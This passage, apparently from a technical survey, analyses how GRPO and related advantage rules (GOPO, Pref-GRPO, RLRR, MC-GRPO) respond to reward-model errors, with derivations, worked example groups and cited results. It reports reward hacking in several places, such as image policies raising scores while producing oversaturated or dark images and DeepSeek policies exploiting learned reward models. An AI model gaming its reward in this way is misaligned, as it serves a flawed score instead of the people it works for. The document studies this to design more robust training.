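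The differences among the three selection rules are about as large as one standard error in the earlier W-MPO runs, so they are weak evidence about which rule is best. W-MPO had reached 52.1 with the same starting model and reward model, using five responses per prompt instead of 32. All three rules also push up only one response per prompt, the highest-scoring of the 32. If the reward model has badly overrated one of the 32, the rules are most likely to choose that one.

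## Signed, normalised advantages in GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which gives each response a signed advantage rather than sorting responses into two sets as W-MPO does. The advantage is zero at the mean score, and its magnitude grows in proportion to the distance from the mean.

### The objective

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that writes the group's $K$ responses to a prompt. The advantage of a response is its deviation divided by the group's spread $s$:

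$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(r_j - \bar r)^2}.$$

If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero. Implementations such as the one in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) add a small constant to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero. Some also compute the spread with $K-1$ instead of $K$, which shrinks every advantage in a group of five by 11%.

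The policy writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and all the tokens of a response share its advantage. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\phi$ to maximise

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, k_{i,t}\Big)\right].$$

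Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the updated policy divided by the probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

The clipping applies PPO's limit to each token. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing once its probability has moved by 20% in the intended direction. Clipping matters only if developers take several update steps on the same responses. *DeepSeekMath* took one step per batch, so every ratio was exactly 1 and the clipping had no effect, which means it gave no protection against a wrong score.

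The last term is the KL penalty, estimated token by token:

$$k_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\phi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\phi} - 1.$$

PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the score. GRPO keeps it separate, so it does not affect the advantage. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that this penalty acts on the policy like the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi_\phi)$, rather than the usual one. The reverse divergence heavily penalises eliminating a response that the reference model would give. For groups of two and $\beta = 0.04$, the paper's formula implies that a response keeps at least 1/26 of its reference probability, however badly it scores.

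### The case for GRPO

PPO trains a second network, the *value network*, to predict a baseline for each response. This network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it must predict a value at every token while the reward model usually scores only the finished response. GRPO instead uses the group's mean score as the baseline.

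Dividing by the spread puts all prompts and reward models on one scale. Multiplying a group's scores by a positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged, so a developer can switch to a reward model with larger scores without retuning the learning rate. The division also makes several scores easy to combine. *GROW* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO's advantage to train a text-to-speech model on both intelligibility and similarity to a given speaker's voice. It normalises each score within the group before adding them, because otherwise the score with the larger variance would dominate the sum.

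The advantage also passes through zero at the mean without the jump in W-MPO. If the middle response's score in group A rises from 0 to 0.01, its advantage rises only to about 0.006. Sign flips near the mean therefore do little harm if the spread of scores is much larger than the reward model's error.

GRPO raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH problems. In a separate comparison with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat a method that reinforces all correct answers equally and ignores incorrect ones. That result supports signed, graded weights, but the improvement could come from the negative signs, the grading or both.

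### How one wrong score affects the whole group

GRPO limits the push that any single response can receive. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and their squares sum to $K$. If one response has the advantage $A_j$, the other $K-1$ advantages must sum to $-A_j$. Their squares then sum to at least $A_j^2/(K-1)$, which happens when they are all equal. So

$$K \;\ge\; A_j^2 + \frac{A_j^2}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}A_j^2, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad |A_j| \le \sqrt{K-1}.$$

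However large a scoring error is, it cannot push the magnitude of an advantage above 2 in a group of five, 2.6 in a group of eight or 7.9 in the groups of 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, the advantage of a wrongly scored response would have no limit.

The other responses bear the cost, because the spread makes each advantage depend on every score in the group. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, work out what happens when an error $\Delta$ is added to one score $r_j$. The mean moves by $\Delta/K$, and the spread becomes

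$$s_\Delta = \sqrt{s^2 + \frac{2\Delta(r_j - \bar r)}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K^2}\Delta^2}.$$

As a positive error grows, the last term dominates. The wrongly scored response's advantage tends to $\sqrt{K-1}$, and every other response's advantage tends to $-1/\sqrt{K-1}$. The difference between the advantages of two correctly scored responses is $(r_i - r_k)/s_\Delta$, which tends to zero, so in the limit training penalises the best correctly scored response as much as the worst. For a negative error, the limiting advantages have the opposite signs.

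Li and colleagues measured this effect on 5,000 groups of 16 responses to mathematics problems, scored by a learned reward model. They shifted one score at a time and recomputed the advantages, without training a policy. A shift of four times the standard deviation of all the scores in the dataset left 14.5% of the original contrast between the other responses, and a shift of 16 times the standard deviation left 3.6%.

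The scores had a standard deviation of 1.165 across the dataset but only about 0.165 within a typical group, so even the smaller of these shifts was 28 times the typical within-group spread. The formula for $s_\Delta$ predicts both results almost exactly. Under the same formula, a much smaller error of about 1.2 points in the score of an average response would halve the contrast between the other responses in a typical group. Such an error wouldn't stand out in the dataset as a whole, where it is about one standard deviation. The test can't show how often reward models make errors of this size, because the researchers added the errors artificially.

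Larger groups raise the bound on a single advantage, but they also dilute the effect of an outlier. When one score dominates, the sum of the positive advantages divided by the group size $K$ is $\sqrt{K-1}/K$. For a group of 64 this is 0.12, compared with about 0.40 when the scores are normally distributed. A huge error in a large group therefore does limited damage to the policy, but the policy loses most of what it could have learned from the other 63 scores.

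### The rule applied to the three groups

The table shows the advantages for the three example groups and for a version of group C in which the third response gets −10 instead of 10.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (correct scores) | +1.41 | +0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| Group B (near-tie) | +1.41 | +0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| Group C (third response wrongly scored 10) | 0 | −0.24 | +1.89 | −0.71 | −0.94 |
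| Third response wrongly scored −10 | +0.94 | +0.71 | −1.89 | +0.24 | 0 |

In group A the advantages are what they should be, including the zero for the middle response.

In group C, the error triples the spread and raises the mean to the best response's score, so that response has an advantage of zero. The second-best response's advantage changes from positive to negative, so training makes it less likely. Only the wrongly scored response has a positive advantage, which is already close to the upper bound of 2. If its score rose to 100, the other four advantages would all lie between −0.45 and −0.55.

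A wrongly low score does the same damage in reverse, raising the probability of the second-worst response and leaving that of the worst unchanged. W-MPO, by contrast, happens to weaken the effect of a wrongly high score and strengthen the effect of a wrongly low one.

An error in the reward scores changes the sign of a response's advantage only if it moves the response across the group mean or moves the mean across the response, as happens to the second response in group C. Swapping the scores of the first two responses in group A leaves both advantages positive, and only their sizes are wrong. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for machine translation, argues that any ranking error within a group misleads GRPO, which is too broad if it means that the policy moves in the wrong direction.

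A common scale has a drawback: group B, the near-tie, gets the same advantages as group A. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) says that in such cases GRPO reinforces some responses at random and suppresses others. The paper's remedy is to train the reward model to space its scores further apart. Widening all the gaps by the same factor would change nothing under GRPO, so this can help only if it widens the real differences more than the noise. The small constant in the denominator doesn't help much. Li and colleagues set it to one millionth in their baseline, far below group B's spread of 0.014.

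In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 unless the scores are tied. Vojnovic and Yun show that, for a question with two possible answers, training until the policy stops changing gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of at least $1-\beta$, however small the score gap. For $\beta = 0.04$, that is at least 96%. Under the standard penalised objective with the same $\beta$, a score gap of 0.01 would move two equally likely answers only to 56% and 44%.

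They show that, in very large groups, dividing by the spread of the scores affects the final policy in the same way as multiplying the KL coefficient by that spread. The KL penalty is therefore weakest where the scores are closest together, which is also where they are most likely to reflect only error.

### Linear and exponential weights

An older family of methods weights each response by $e^{\tau d_i}$, where $d_i$ is the deviation and $\tau$ sets how strongly the scores affect the weight. Yang and colleagues derive GRPO's weight from this exponential, which is approximately $1 + \tau d_i$ for small deviations. Dropping the 1, absorbing $\tau$ into the learning rate and dividing by the spread gives GRPO's advantage.

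The dropped 1 matters because it is the same for good and bad responses. When the responses were written earlier or by another model, it trains the policy to imitate all of them. When they are fresh responses from the policy, its average effect on the log-probabilities is zero, so it only adds noise. The useful part of the weight is only about $\tau s$ times as large as this common part. Since the spread differs between prompts and changes during training, Yang and colleagues argue that no fixed $\tau$ works well everywhere.

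Exponential weights are also far more vulnerable to wrongly high scores than to wrongly low ones, while GRPO is equally vulnerable to both. With $\tau = 1$, each response's share of the total exponential weight equals its InfoNCA target, so the noise in group B again has almost no effect and the wrongly scored response in group C again gets nearly all the weight. If that response scores −10 instead, its weight is close to zero and the other four keep their correct order.

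Some methods combine the two. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains models to ask users useful questions, takes the exponential of GRPO's normalised advantage, $e^{A_i/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the wrongly scored response in group C would get 71% of the weight instead of nearly all of it. But groups A and B would again get identical weights, because the method normalises the scores before taking the exponential.

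With negative weights, the objective can keep improving just by making bad responses less likely, because a response's log-probability has no lower bound. Exponential weights avoid this risk. Yang and colleagues found the same problem in their speech model's loss and limit it with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. In GRPO, the KL penalty and clipping serve this purpose.

### From checkable answers to learned scores

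DeepSeek developed GRPO for mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. *DeepSeekMath* used scores from a learned reward model whose training labels came from such checks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) scored reasoning tasks by rules alone because DeepSeek had seen policies exploit learned reward models in large-scale training.

Rules can't score every task, so the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a learned reward model for tasks without a definitive answer, such as creative writing. R1's final training phase also used GRPO with learned scores for helpfulness and safety, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

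The change in the type of score matters because right-or-wrong marks keep the spread within narrow limits. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the spread is $\sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$ if $k$ of $K$ answers are correct. In a group of eight, it is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most about 1.5, compared with 100 for groups A and B.

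When answers are marked only right or wrong, a group whose answers all get the same mark has zero advantages and drops out of the policy gradient. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of over 215,000 problems. A learned reward model almost never gives exact ties. It would assign slightly different scores to eight correct answers, and GRPO would scale those differences to unit standard deviation. Some of them might reflect real quality, such as a clearer explanation, but the normalisation scales up noise in the same way.

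An outlier also means something different when rewards come from a learned model rather than a correctness check. When only one of eight answers is correct, its advantage reaches the bound of 2.6 and the others get −0.38. This is desirable because the policy most needs to learn from rare successes on hard problems. A learned reward model produces nearly the same advantages when it badly overrates one of eight responses.

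Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give another reason why GRPO suits checkable answers. When groups are large and answers are marked right or wrong, its updates follow the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. This function rises with $p$, so dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes how much each prompt counts but not what the policy should do on it. If the checks are accurate, the best policy is still the one that always answers correctly, whereas with a learned reward model it is one that gets high scores, whether or not the scores are right.

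Checkable answers don't remove all errors. GRPO is still the typical choice for training agents that zoom into large images, and *ViRA* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) finds that these agents often guess from common sense instead of reading the relevant detail. A lucky guess gets the same score, and so the same advantage, as a correct reading.

*DeepSeekMath* itself warned that existing training methods rely fully on the reward signal. It cited PRM800K, a dataset of reasoning steps in which about 20% of the labels were wrong even though trained annotators had labelled the steps carefully. The paper named algorithms robust to noisy rewards as a goal for future work.

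## Using only the order of the scores

In GRPO, one extreme score can wipe out the differences between all the others, because the advantages depend on the distances between scores. Choi and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on comparisons learns which of two responses is better but not by how much, so policy training should use only the order of the scores in each group. They call their method group ordinal policy optimisation (GOPO). An unrelated method with the same acronym, *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (2026), uses the deviations in the scores, not just their order.

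*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He et al., 2026) gives a further reason to distrust the distances between scores. For one comparison with a score gap of $\delta$, the derivative of the reward model's loss is $\sigma(\delta) - 1$, which is negative for every finite gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. If annotators judge each pair only once and the reward model can fit every label, the gaps keep growing throughout training, and their size partly reflects how long training lasted. The argument is weaker when annotators disagree about similar pairs, because a wide gap then raises the loss on the labels that contradict it.

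### Evenly spaced advantages

GOPO ranks the $K$ responses in a group from $\rho_i = 1$ for the highest score to $\rho_i = K$ for the lowest, and sets

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{K-1}.$$

The best response gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. In a group of eight, the positive advantages are 2, 1.43, 0.86 and 0.29. The rest of GRPO's objective stays the same. The advantages for the example groups, and for the version of group C with a score of −10, are as follows.

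| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (correct scores) | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Group B (near-tie) | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Group C (third response wrongly scored 10) | +1 | 0 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Third response wrongly scored −10 | +2 | +1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

In group C, the truly best response still becomes more likely, whereas GRPO gives it an advantage of zero. A single wrong score, however extreme, moves each of the other responses by at most one rank and never changes their order relative to each other. In a group of eight, it can reverse the sign of the advantage for at most one correctly scored response, and that advantage only changes from 0.29 to −0.29 or the reverse.

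GOPO still gives the wrongly scored response itself the largest possible advantage. This maximum of 2 equals GRPO's upper bound in a group of five and is lower than GRPO's only in larger groups. A response also receives the maximum whenever an error puts it first, however small its lead. Suppose the third response in group A scores 2.01, just above the best response's 2. GRPO gives the two responses almost equal advantages, 0.99 and 0.98, but GOPO gives them 2 and 1. Ranks therefore protect against very large errors but exaggerate errors that are just large enough to change the order. The warning in *GRRM* about ranking errors applies more to GOPO than to GRPO, because in GOPO every swap of neighbours changes both advantages by $4/(K-1)$, however close the scores are.

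Like GRPO, GOPO treats the near-tie in group B as a real ranking, but it also does this to near-ties in groups that contain a clear difference. If seven of eight responses are equally good and score almost the same, while the eighth scores 4 points lower, GRPO gives the seven about +0.38 each and the eighth −2.65. GOPO spreads the seven from +2 down to −1.43, so training suppresses three good responses because of noise. Choi and colleagues want to amplify "small but reliable ordinal differences", but GOPO discards the size of the differences and so has no way to separate reliable ones from noise.

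In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) recover some of that information by having a judge model compare each pair of responses twice, with the order of presentation swapped. If the verdict changes, they treat the pair as tied and drop both responses from the update. A judge that consistently prefers longer responses would pass this check, so they also reduce the reward of long winners.

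### Why GOPO's updates are larger

Choi and colleagues explain part of GOPO's speed by the size of its gradient. Let $X_i$ be the gradient vector that response $i$ contributes, so that one prompt's update is $g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i A_i X_i$. Hold the advantages fixed, and let $\xi$ be the noise in $g$, meaning its deviation from its average. If the noise in different responses' vectors is uncorrelated and has the same expected squared length $\sigma_X^2$, then

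$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{K}\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i^2\right].$$

The average squared advantage is 1 in GRPO. For GOPO's evenly spaced values it is

$$\frac{4(K+1)}{3(K-1)},$$

which is 4 for a group of two, about 1.7 for a group of eight and 4/3 in the limit of very large groups. At $K=8$, the noise in GOPO's gradient is thus about 1.3 times as long as in GRPO's.

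This factor comes from setting the top advantage to 2, not from ranking. If the advantages ran from 1.53 to −1.53, the factor at $K=8$ would be 1. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31 would enlarge its gradient just as the larger range enlarges GOPO's.

A longer gradient $g$ moves the policy farther. After a plain gradient step of size $\eta$, the KL divergence between the new and old policies is approximately $\frac{\eta^2}{2} g^\top F g$, where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Lengthening $g$ by a factor of 1.31 therefore multiplies the divergence per step by 1.7. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so it would cancel much of this increase. Even with Adam, larger advantages make the KL penalty relatively weaker, as if its coefficient $\beta$ were about a quarter smaller.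 Choi and colleagues report a steep rise in KL under GOPO, which they attribute to the larger gradients.

They also suggest that GRPO's gradients tend to grow with the group size while GOPO's stay bounded. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it gives only a loose upper limit for GRPO. If no $X_i$ is longer than $C$, then

$$\lVert g \rVert \le \frac{C}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |A_i| \le C\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i^2} = C$$

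for GRPO at any group size, which is tighter than the limit of $2C$ that they prove for GOPO.

### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation (the TL;DR dataset) and chat (UltraChat). The smallest model trained for 500 steps and the others for about half as many. GPT-5 then compared the GOPO and GRPO policies' responses, which were shown in random order. It chose a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the response that won on most of them won the comparison.

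The first two win-rate columns show GOPO's win rates averaged over three sampling temperatures, and the first also averages over all checkpoints. The last two columns show when GOPO reached GRPO's final score on held-out prompts, and how often the GOPO policy from that earlier point beat the final GRPO policy.

| Policy | Task | Win rate, all checkpoints | Win rate, end of training | Step at which GOPO matched GRPO's final score | Win rate at matched score |
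|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Summaries | 57% | 56% | 100 | 52% |
| 8B | Chat | 53% | 57% | 125 | 53% |
| 4B | Summaries | 53% | 51% | 125 | 50% |
| 4B | Chat | 53% | 54% | 175 | 52% |
| 1.7B | Summaries | 55% | 56% | 250 | 52% |
| 1.7B | Chat | 51% | 52% | – | – |

GOPO has a small lead in every row. But it won less than half the time in 22 of the 168 comparisons behind these averages, which contradicts Choi and colleagues' claim that it is "guaranteed to either tie or win" whenever training stops.

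GOPO's larger updates could explain much of its lead over GRPO. Both methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and the judge compared policies after equal numbers of training steps. For the two larger models, the stopping point depended only on GOPO's KL divergence. Choi and colleagues report no GRPO run with updates as large as GOPO's and no comparison at equal KL, so the experiments do not separate the effect of ranking from the effect of moving the policy faster.

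The last column comes closest to such a test. If using ranks made the policy less likely to exploit reward-model errors, GOPO's responses should be clearly better than GRPO's at the same score. The judge rated them about equal, which suggests that GOPO mainly reached a similar policy sooner. The 1.7B model also improved faster with GOPO on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions. That result doesn't depend on a judge, but the difference in update size could explain it too.

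### Illusory advantage and win rates

Image generation offers a better-controlled test of ranking. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with GRPO and found that the scores kept rising while the images deteriorated. With HPSv2 as the reward model, image quality collapsed around step 160 and the colours became oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images grew unnaturally dark.

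Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to what they call *illusory advantage*. Reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images, so GRPO's normalisation turns trivial differences into large advantages, and the policy learns to produce whatever happens to score slightly higher. As evidence, they note that HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's and that HPSv2 led to reward hacking sooner. The two reward models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

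Their method, Pref-GRPO, uses a model that compares two images at a time. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it beats:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}(y_i \succ y_j).$$

GRPO then normalises the win rates like any other scores. If the verdicts are consistent with one another, five images have win rates of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which normalisation turns into 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. These are GOPO's advantages scaled down to GRPO's usual size.

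The spread of consistent win rates is never tiny, even when the images barely differ. Five nearly identical images would get the same advantages as group B gets under GRPO. Pref-GRPO therefore still amplifies small differences, and it helps only to the extent that direct comparisons order similar images more accurately than separate scores do. Wang and colleagues call the method "intrinsically robust to small biases", but this is doubtful because a slight preference for dark images could decide every close comparison, and those wins would count in full.

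Pref-GRPO nevertheless worked well. On UniGenBench, where another AI model checks whether images match their prompts, it scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for training on UnifiedReward's scores and 61.3 before training. It also did best on three measures of image quality that none of the methods had used in training. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random reduced its score only to 67.9. Such flips pull all win rates towards one half but preserve their expected order, so this test is weak evidence about the effect of consistent biases.

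### Ranking or a better judge

Pref-GRPO changed both the form of the reward and the model that supplied it. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues also converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. Niu and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on scores from two reward models, Skywork and URM, and then on the ranks of those scores. They also trained a *ranking reward model*, which reads several responses together and orders them. Because GRPO normalises both kinds of reward, these tests avoid the difference in advantage size that complicates the GOPO results.

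| Benchmark and reward model | Trained on scores | Same scores turned into ranks | Model that compares responses directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| GenEval, UnifiedReward | 67.3 | 68.1 | 70.5 |
| WritingBench, Skywork | 72.9 | 73.6 | 81.3 |
| WritingBench, URM | 73.1 | 74.7 | 81.3 |

GenEval is another test of how well images match their prompts, and WritingBench uses a critic model to grade writing. Discarding the distances between scores gained 0.7 to 1.6 points, and switching to a model that compares responses directly gained another 2.4 to 7.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relative objective is the main stabilising factor, because the converted scores visibly reduced the dark style. On the benchmarks, however, most of the improvement seems to have come from the comparison model's better verdicts.

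Direct comparisons of text don't always beat scores. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, using the same judge model for every kind of reward. After one pass through the training data, pairwise win rates gave a benchmark score of 46.3, against 42.8 for the best method that scored each response separately. After a second pass, the figures were 50.6 and 50.7 respectively. Repeated tournaments among the responses scored up to 55.1, but some tournament settings did worse than plain win rates. The judge that supplied the training rewards also graded the final reports, so the policies may partly have learned its preferences.

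Comparing every pair also takes longer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of sixteen.

### Adding ranks to checkable answers

Niu and colleagues also use ranks where a program can check answers. Their method, RLRR (reinforcement learning with relative rewards), adds a small rank term to the usual mark of 1 or 0:

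$$s_i = s_i^{\text{rule}} + \tau \tanh\!\left(\frac{K}{\rho_i} - 1\right), \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

The rank term never exceeds 0.1, so an incorrect answer can't outscore a correct one. It matters most when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, because plain GRPO learns nothing from them. The function hardly distinguishes between the top ranks, although Niu and colleagues present it as a strong boost for them. In a group of eight, the top three responses gain 0.100, 0.100 and 0.093, while the bottom three gain 0.032, 0.014 and 0.

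RLRR ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and shorter correct answers above longer ones. The ranking reward model orders correct answers of similar length and all the incorrect answers. When every answer is correct, normalisation would give the lower-ranked ones negative advantages. RLRR therefore keeps the advantage of any correct answer at or above −0.001 and that of any incorrect answer at or below 0.001.

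With an 8-billion-parameter model, RLRR raised the average on eight mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 62.9 to 65.9, and on two logic benchmarks from 54.3 to 64.8. Most of this kind of gain may not come from the reward model's ranking. In a smaller experiment, GRPO averaged 36.3 and RLRR 38.0, but randomly ordering the answers within the correct and incorrect sets still gave 37.5. A likely explanation is that any order lets the policy learn from groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, which GRPO would skip. In another comparison, the advantage over GRPO was 1.0 point with groups of eight and disappeared with groups of sixteen, where such uniform groups are less common.

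### When the gaps carry information

Discarding the gaps between scores also discards information about how much each difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that improves the style on two prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is far more useful. They prove that no algorithm based only on which response people prefer can always select the best model, because the same preferences are compatible with different views of what matters most. GOPO has the same limitation, since it gives every prompt the same set of advantages.

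However, the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores is a poor measure of how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone would prefer a response with an obvious spelling mistake corrected, or with dangerous medical advice removed, so the model assigns both improvements a similarly large gap. This supports Choi and colleagues' distrust of the gaps. Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting better data instead. They asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, which took only 6–10% longer than asking which was better. On held-out pairs, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain preferences.

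Other kinds of labels can also make the gaps more informative. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement among annotators to teach reward models how strong a preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains them on graded judgements. Compared with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, this reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 433 to 282, and the average score gap in those pairs from 3.8 to 0.5. Part of the second drop could reflect a narrower range of scores. But if errors do occur mostly where the gap is small, the gap shows which comparisons to distrust, and GOPO discards that information. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the gaps and shrinks each one according to the uncertainty of the two scores.

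## Robust centres and bounded weights

GRPO keeps the gaps between scores, so one extreme score can distort the whole group. GOPO prevents this by discarding the gaps. A third approach keeps the gaps but limits the influence of any single score. It uses methods from robust statistics, which studies estimates that a few bad measurements cannot ruin. The simplest such estimate is the median, the middle value of the ordered scores.

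### The median as baseline

Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, replaces the group's mean with its median $b$, and the spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from $b$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - b}{\mathrm{MAD} + \varepsilon}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_j |r_j - b|.$$

$\varepsilon$ is a small constant, as in GRPO implementations. To train on an even number of responses $K$, the method has the policy generate $K+1$. The response with the middle score has an advantage of zero, so the method drops it and the update takes no more compute than before.

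Kim's main concern is sampling noise in the mean. The ideal baseline is $\mu$, the policy's average score over all the responses it might write to the prompt, and a group's mean only estimates it. *CoRPO* (2025) splits the deviation into a true part and an error that the whole group shares:

$$r_i - \bar r = (r_i - \mu) + (\mu - \bar r).$$

The group mean falls below $\mu$ in about half of all groups, and any response that scores between the two gets a positive advantage although it is worse than average. The opposite error also occurs, even if every score is correct. If scores are normally distributed, a response that is a quarter of a standard deviation better than average will fall below its group's mean, and so get a negative advantage, about 33% of the time in groups of four and 17% in groups of sixteen.

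To measure sign errors, Kim sampled 128 responses to each of 250 prompts and treated the signs computed from all 128 as correct. Small random subsets often gave the wrong sign, especially subsets of two or four responses, and the median gave fewer wrong signs than the mean.

The median is steadier than the mean when scores contain outliers, but for normally distributed scores its variance in large groups is about 57% higher. With right-or-wrong marks, the mean can't flip a sign because it always lies between the two marks. Flips require at least three different scores, which Kim's automatic checks can produce through partial credit or a bonus for correct formatting.

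Kim also deliberately flipped the signs of a random fraction of the advantages while training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on GSM8K in groups of eight. Final accuracy fell steadily as the fraction grew, and flipping 5% lowered it by about 4 points. This supports the assumption by Ono and colleagues that sign flips do serious harm, but flips caused by a noisy mean are probably less harmful than random ones. A shift in the mean flips only the responses that score close to it, whose advantages are small, whereas random flipping affects the best and worst responses as often as any others.

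### Results by group size

The table shows accuracy averaged over five model-dataset pairs. The models have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the datasets are GSM8K and MATH. The last two columns repeat the comparison with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by any scale.

| Responses trained on per prompt | GRPO | MC-GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Dr. GRPO with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 78.5 |
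| 4 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| 8 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 79.9 |

The median did better in 29 of the 30 underlying comparisons, and it helped most in the smallest groups. The gains with Dr. GRPO show that the median helps even without the MAD.

The extra response does not explain MC-GRPO's gains. In a control with Qwen3-1.7B, Kim gave ordinary GRPO one extra response and dropped the one with the smallest advantage. With four training responses, this control reached 80.4%, compared with 81.3% for ordinary GRPO and 84.0% for MC-GRPO. Generating the extra responses made MC-GRPO's training 6–26% slower.

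Fewer sign flips may not fully explain the improvement either, because with right-or-wrong marks the median also changes which answers the policy learns from. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) shows this for any baseline that is a quantile of the group's marks, including the median. If most answers are wrong, the baseline is 0 and only the rare correct answers affect the update. If most are right, only the failures do. Kim's rewards are close to right-or-wrong marks, so some of the improvement may come from this focus on the rarer outcome.

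When more than half of the responses share a score, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by $\varepsilon$ alone. If correct answers score 2, wrong answers score 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, one wrong answer among five would get an advantage of −20,000. The optimiser's rescaling may compensate for such values, or the code may handle ties differently from the printed formula.

Kim used no learned reward model and acknowledges that the benefit may not carry over to one. The experiments therefore support using the median when groups are small, but they provide little evidence about errors in reward-model scores.

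### Why a robust centre is not enough

Group C, in which the reward model wrongly gives the third response a 10, illustrates the strengths and limits of the median. The group's median is 1 and its mean is 2. The table gives the advantages under GRPO and under two rules that use the median. The first rule divides by the MAD, and the second divides by the root-mean-square distance from the median, the closest equivalent of the standard deviation.

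| Response in group C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | −0.24 | +1.89 | −0.71 | −0.94 |
| Median and MAD (MC-GRPO) | +0.50 | 0 | +4.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Median and root-mean-square distance | +0.23 | 0 | +2.06 | −0.46 | −0.69 |

Both median rules improve the signs of the advantages, so the truly best response becomes more likely and the second-best no longer becomes less likely. But MC-GRPO more than doubles the advantage of the wrongly scored response, and a score of 100 would raise it to 49.5. The other median rule keeps that advantage near 2 but shrinks the advantages of all the other responses, and a score of 100 would leave them between −0.07 and +0.02.

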